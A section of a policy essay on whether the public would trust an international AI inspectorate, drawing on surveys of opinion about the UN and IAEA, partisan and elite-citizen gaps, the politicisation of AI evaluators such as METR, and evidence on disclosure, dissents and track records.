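Fagan and Armeli found that favourable opinion of the UN had fallen significantly in ten countries since Pew last asked, including from 80% to 63% in Nigeria in a single year and from 74% to 61% in South Korea. However, Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (2023) found no general long-term decline in how legitimate citizens consider international organisations. An inspectorate founded when such organisations are unpopular would not necessarily stay unpopular itself.

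The most relevant survey, and the oldest, is the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Survey* (2005), for which a polling firm asked about 18,000 people in 18 countries whether the agency's inspections were effective in monitoring countries' nuclear programmes. On average, 29% thought they were and 46% thought they were not. About three-quarters gave an opinion, but only about a quarter had heard or read "a lot" or "some" about the agency, so at least about half of the respondents were judging inspectors they knew little or nothing about. Most people would probably know just as little about an AI inspectorate and form their opinion of it from what politicians and journalists said.

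### Democrats and Republicans

Americans' views of the UN differ widely by political ideology. According to Fagan and Armeli, 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives view it favourably. American liberals like it about as much as Swedes do, and American conservatives about as much as the Japanese do.

The size of the division depends on the question. YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026) gives opinions of the UN by party from an April poll of 1,118 adult citizens. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Support Working Through the United Nations* (2025) reports what 2,148 adults thought in July 2025 about strengthening the UN and making decisions there. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on US Participation in the UN and ICC*, University of Maryland researchers told 1,209 adults in June 2025 what each organisation does and what it costs before asking whether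 the United States should take part.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion of the UN (YouGov) | 78% | 37% | 41 |
| The US should be readier to decide within the UN, even if it must sometimes accept a policy that is not its first choice (Chicago Council on Global Affairs) | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| Strengthening the UN is a very important goal (Chicago Council on Global Affairs) | 62% | 29% | 33 |
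| The US should take part in the WHO (Program for Public Consultation) | 91% | 70% | 21 |
| The US should take part in the IAEA (Program for Public Consultation) | 83% | 77% | 6 |

The partisan gap on strengthening the UN is the widest since the Chicago Council first asked in 1974. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 62% oppose working through the UN if it means compromising on American preferences, while 63% of other Republicans favour it.

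The IAEA result, in the last row, is the most encouraging for an inspectorate. The respondents knew that the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and reports to the Security Council, and about as many Republicans as Democrats wanted the United States to belong to it. The gap between the parties was the smallest among the seven bodies with published results for both. Technical inspection may be less partisan than the UN as a whole.

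But the figure doesn't show that Americans support inspecting American companies, because they probably think of the IAEA as an agency that inspects countries like Iran. The respondents had also just read a balanced briefing, which few voters will do before forming an opinion of an AI treaty. And someone can want the United States to belong to an organisation because they distrust it and want to monitor it.

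### The gap between elites and citizens

Officials who negotiate an agreement may overestimate how much the public will like it. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared the views of citizens and elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They used nationally representative surveys of citizens from 2017 to 2019 and interviewed 599 people in leading positions in bureaucracies, political parties, business, civil society, the media and research.

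Citizens and elites rated their confidence in six organisations, including the UN and the WHO, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Citizens averaged 1.4 and elites 1.8. The gap was largest for the UN, at 0.6. Among elites, bureaucrats differed most from citizens, also by 0.6, and civil society leaders differed least, by 0.2. In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than elites.

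No complete list of elites exists, so the researchers chose them by quota, and the averages describe only those interviewed. They found a similar gap of 0.4 in confidence in national governments. People who trust institutions at home tend to trust them abroad, and this helped explain the gap in nearly every setting. Income, education and political values mattered too, especially in the United States.

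This suggests that the people negotiating an AI inspectorate are unrepresentative of the public. Relying on an international body to make up for distrust of the national government is also risky, because the same citizens may distrust both.

The researchers define legitimacy as a belief that an institution's authority is appropriate, but they measure it by asking about confidence. Their results therefore cannot show whether citizens who lack confidence think the UN does its job badly or think it should not have the job.

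### Fair procedure, good results and what politicians say

An inspectorate could try to win people over by following fair procedures or by catching violations. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested both approaches in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*. They ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. Participants read varying descriptions of organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change, some about how an organisation makes decisions and others about what it achieves.

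In one experiment, people viewed an organisation more favourably when its procedures or results seemed democratic, expert or fair. But fewer of these qualities mattered for security organisations than for economic ones, and an AI inspectorate would probably look more like a security organisation. The experiment also measured reactions to a short description, so its findings may not hold in a political fight lasting years.

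In such a fight, the inspectorate would be competing with its critics to persuade the public. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) write in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, that citizens notice when elites praise or criticise international organisations and adjust their opinions, more so under some conditions than others. Their earlier experiment, *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), covered almost 10,000 people in three countries. Statements by national governments and civil society groups affected opinions more than statements by the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise.

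An inspectorate is unlikely to defend itself well through press releases, even good ones. If a president attacks it, the most useful reply would come from someone else, such as a senator from the president's party or a respected national scientific academy.

### Who people want to oversee AI

Most Americans are unhappy with how companies and the government handle AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. According to Gallup (2026), only 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

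In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The voters agreed much less on who should regulate AI.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When asked directly, about three-quarters said they wanted international laws on AI. Support for such laws doesn't necessarily mean support for international inspectors, because someone may want every country to follow the same rule and still expect their own government to enforce it at home.

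The same caution applies to a poll that supporters of a slowdown are likely to quote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults held that view in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The question covered only the pace of development, not whether the government should slow AI down or whether foreign inspectors should check that it had.

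Separate polls on AI and the UN reveal little about how many people both think AI is moving too fast and like the UN. If 64% hold the first view and 54% hold the second, the share who hold both could be anywhere from 18% (64 + 54 − 100) to 54%. Among Democrats, using YouGov's figure for the UN, it must be at least 54%. Among Republicans, it could be between zero and 37%. These bounds are rough because the polls questioned different people at different times. Liking the UN is also only a weak sign that someone would trust AI inspectors.

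Labow also reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% put more trust in the Democrats and 21% in the Republicans. An inspectorate that people associated with one party would therefore start with the trust of less than a quarter of adults. One seen as nonpartisan might do better, but the attacks on existing evaluators suggest that this reputation would be hard to establish.

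### How evaluators became a political issue

Private evaluators were little known outside the AI industry until September 2026, when Amodei and Altman promised to let them into their companies. Within a week, Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and effective altruism.

The criticism of METR's social ties had a factual basis. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well qualified to evaluate models.

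These replies are reasonable, but they address only conflicts of interest, and the dispute was also about political identity. Once people see an evaluator as part of a movement, they can judge its findings by what they think of the movement. The evaluator could not rebut both accusations with any single finding, because critics can attribute reassuring findings to friendship with the companies and alarming ones to effective altruism.

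The suggested replacements also had problems. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies, but a White House official also told Curi that those companies had the most expertise and needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier developer himself, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer. Carmack's reputation might convince people who had never heard of METR, but they still would not know how he had reached a conclusion, and any trust based on his reputation would end when he left.

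An international inspectorate would face the same treatment, and its critics would have more material to use. Trump has already condemned "globalist" control of AI, and critics could circulate a photograph of a Chinese official entering Anthropic's offices without having to explain the objection. Chinese commentators could object in much the same way to an American inspector at DeepSeek.

### What might earn belief

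The 2019 experiment gives some support for publishing the inspectors' methods, since it found that people cared about how organisations reach decisions. Few citizens would read a manual on sampling job logs, so publication would mainly help by letting outside experts say whether the methods were sound. The public could then learn of the experts' verdict.

The evidence on dissenting opinions comes from courts. Michael Salamone's experiments on the US Supreme Court, in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014), suggest that on some prominent issues a dissent can make people who dislike a ruling more willing to accept it, apparently because it shows that someone argued their side. This is a reason to publish, where secrecy allows, the dissents that inspectors attach to their reports. But Americans know that judges disagree about the law, whereas they might take a disagreement about whether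 a training run happened as a sign that the inspectors did not know.

The effect of mixing nationalities on a team is harder to assess. If people listen to their own government more than to an international body, an inspector from their own country may be able to vouch for a report at home. This is only an inference from the experiments on what politicians say, and the vouching could easily fail because opponents would point to any colleague from the rival state.

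Disclosing conflicts of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those who secretly earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, and those who had to disclose this suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An inspectorate should therefore remove the conflicts it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure also gives critics material, as METR has discovered, but hiding the same facts until a journalist found them would probably do more damage.

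Of the ways inspectors might earn public trust, a record of findings unwelcome to the company has the best evidence, though it is indirect. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that an American health law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. The correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had no obvious reason to defend a law that the party opposed. Similarly, inspectors who had criticised a company several times would be more convincing when they cleared it.

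A record of accurate findings takes years to build, and people may not notice it. By 2004 it was clear that the UN inspectors had been right about Iraq's stockpiles, and that the IAEA's inspectors had been right to report no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Yet in the IAEA's own survey a year later, far more people called its inspections ineffective than effective. Some respondents may have been thinking of North Korea or Iran, but being right about Iraq, the most famous case, had evidently not been enough to win the public's confidence.
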